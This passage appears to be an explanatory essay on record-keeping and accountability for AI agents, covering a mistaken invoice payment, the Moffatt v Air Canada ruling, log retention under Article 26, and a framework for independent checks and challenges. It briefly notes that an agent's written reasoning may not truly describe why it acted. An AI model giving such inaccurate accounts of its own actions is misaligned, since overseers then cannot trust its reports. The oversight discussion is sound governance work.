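Many logs contain only the payment and the name of the person who approved it. This makes the clerk look responsible, because the log leaves out everything that would explain the approval. Including a copy of the screen and a record of the workload would be fairer to the clerk and help the company prevent the next mistake.

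Investigators can't rely on the agent's own explanation because, as IMDA warns, the reasoning a model writes out may not accurately describe why it acted. They can learn more by giving the same invoice to the same version of the agent several times and changing one detail at a time. If the agent chooses correctly once the old supplier's record is removed, that record probably helped cause the mistake.

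Missing records can also decide a case. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Air Canada relied on contract terms that it never produced, and the tribunal rejected that defence. The tribunal also accepted Moffatt's figure of C$380 for the reduced fare, assuming that the airline would have provided evidence of a different fare if it had any.

Companies need to keep records long enough to defend themselves in a dispute. Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. Moffatt used the chatbot in November 2022, and the tribunal decided the case 15 months later, in February 2024. A company that deletes its logs after six months could lose evidence it needs for such a case.

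Shi and DiFranzo argue that accountability needs somebody with the power to ask questions, judge the answers and require a correction, even when the log of an agent's actions is complete. They follow an action through seven stages: permission, action, record, checkpoint, independent check, repair and challenge. Of their 63 public sources, 37 clearly described monitoring records, but only 4 described an independent check and only one described a way to challenge what an agent had done.

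An outsider needs much less than the full log. Northfield Packaging needs to know what happened to its invoice, who is responsible for correcting it and how to dispute the result. Shi and DiFranzo suggest giving each group its own view of the records, linked by a common reference number for the action. Northfield could then complain about payment 2291 without seeing the company's other accounts, and the company could use the reference number to find the matching prompt and approval.

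Detailed records can harm employees. Response times could show that the clerk was overworked, but a manager could also use them to punish slow workers, and people who expect this may approve requests faster. A company can reduce the problem by using response times to adjust workloads, and by letting the clerk see the same records as the manager in any disciplinary case.
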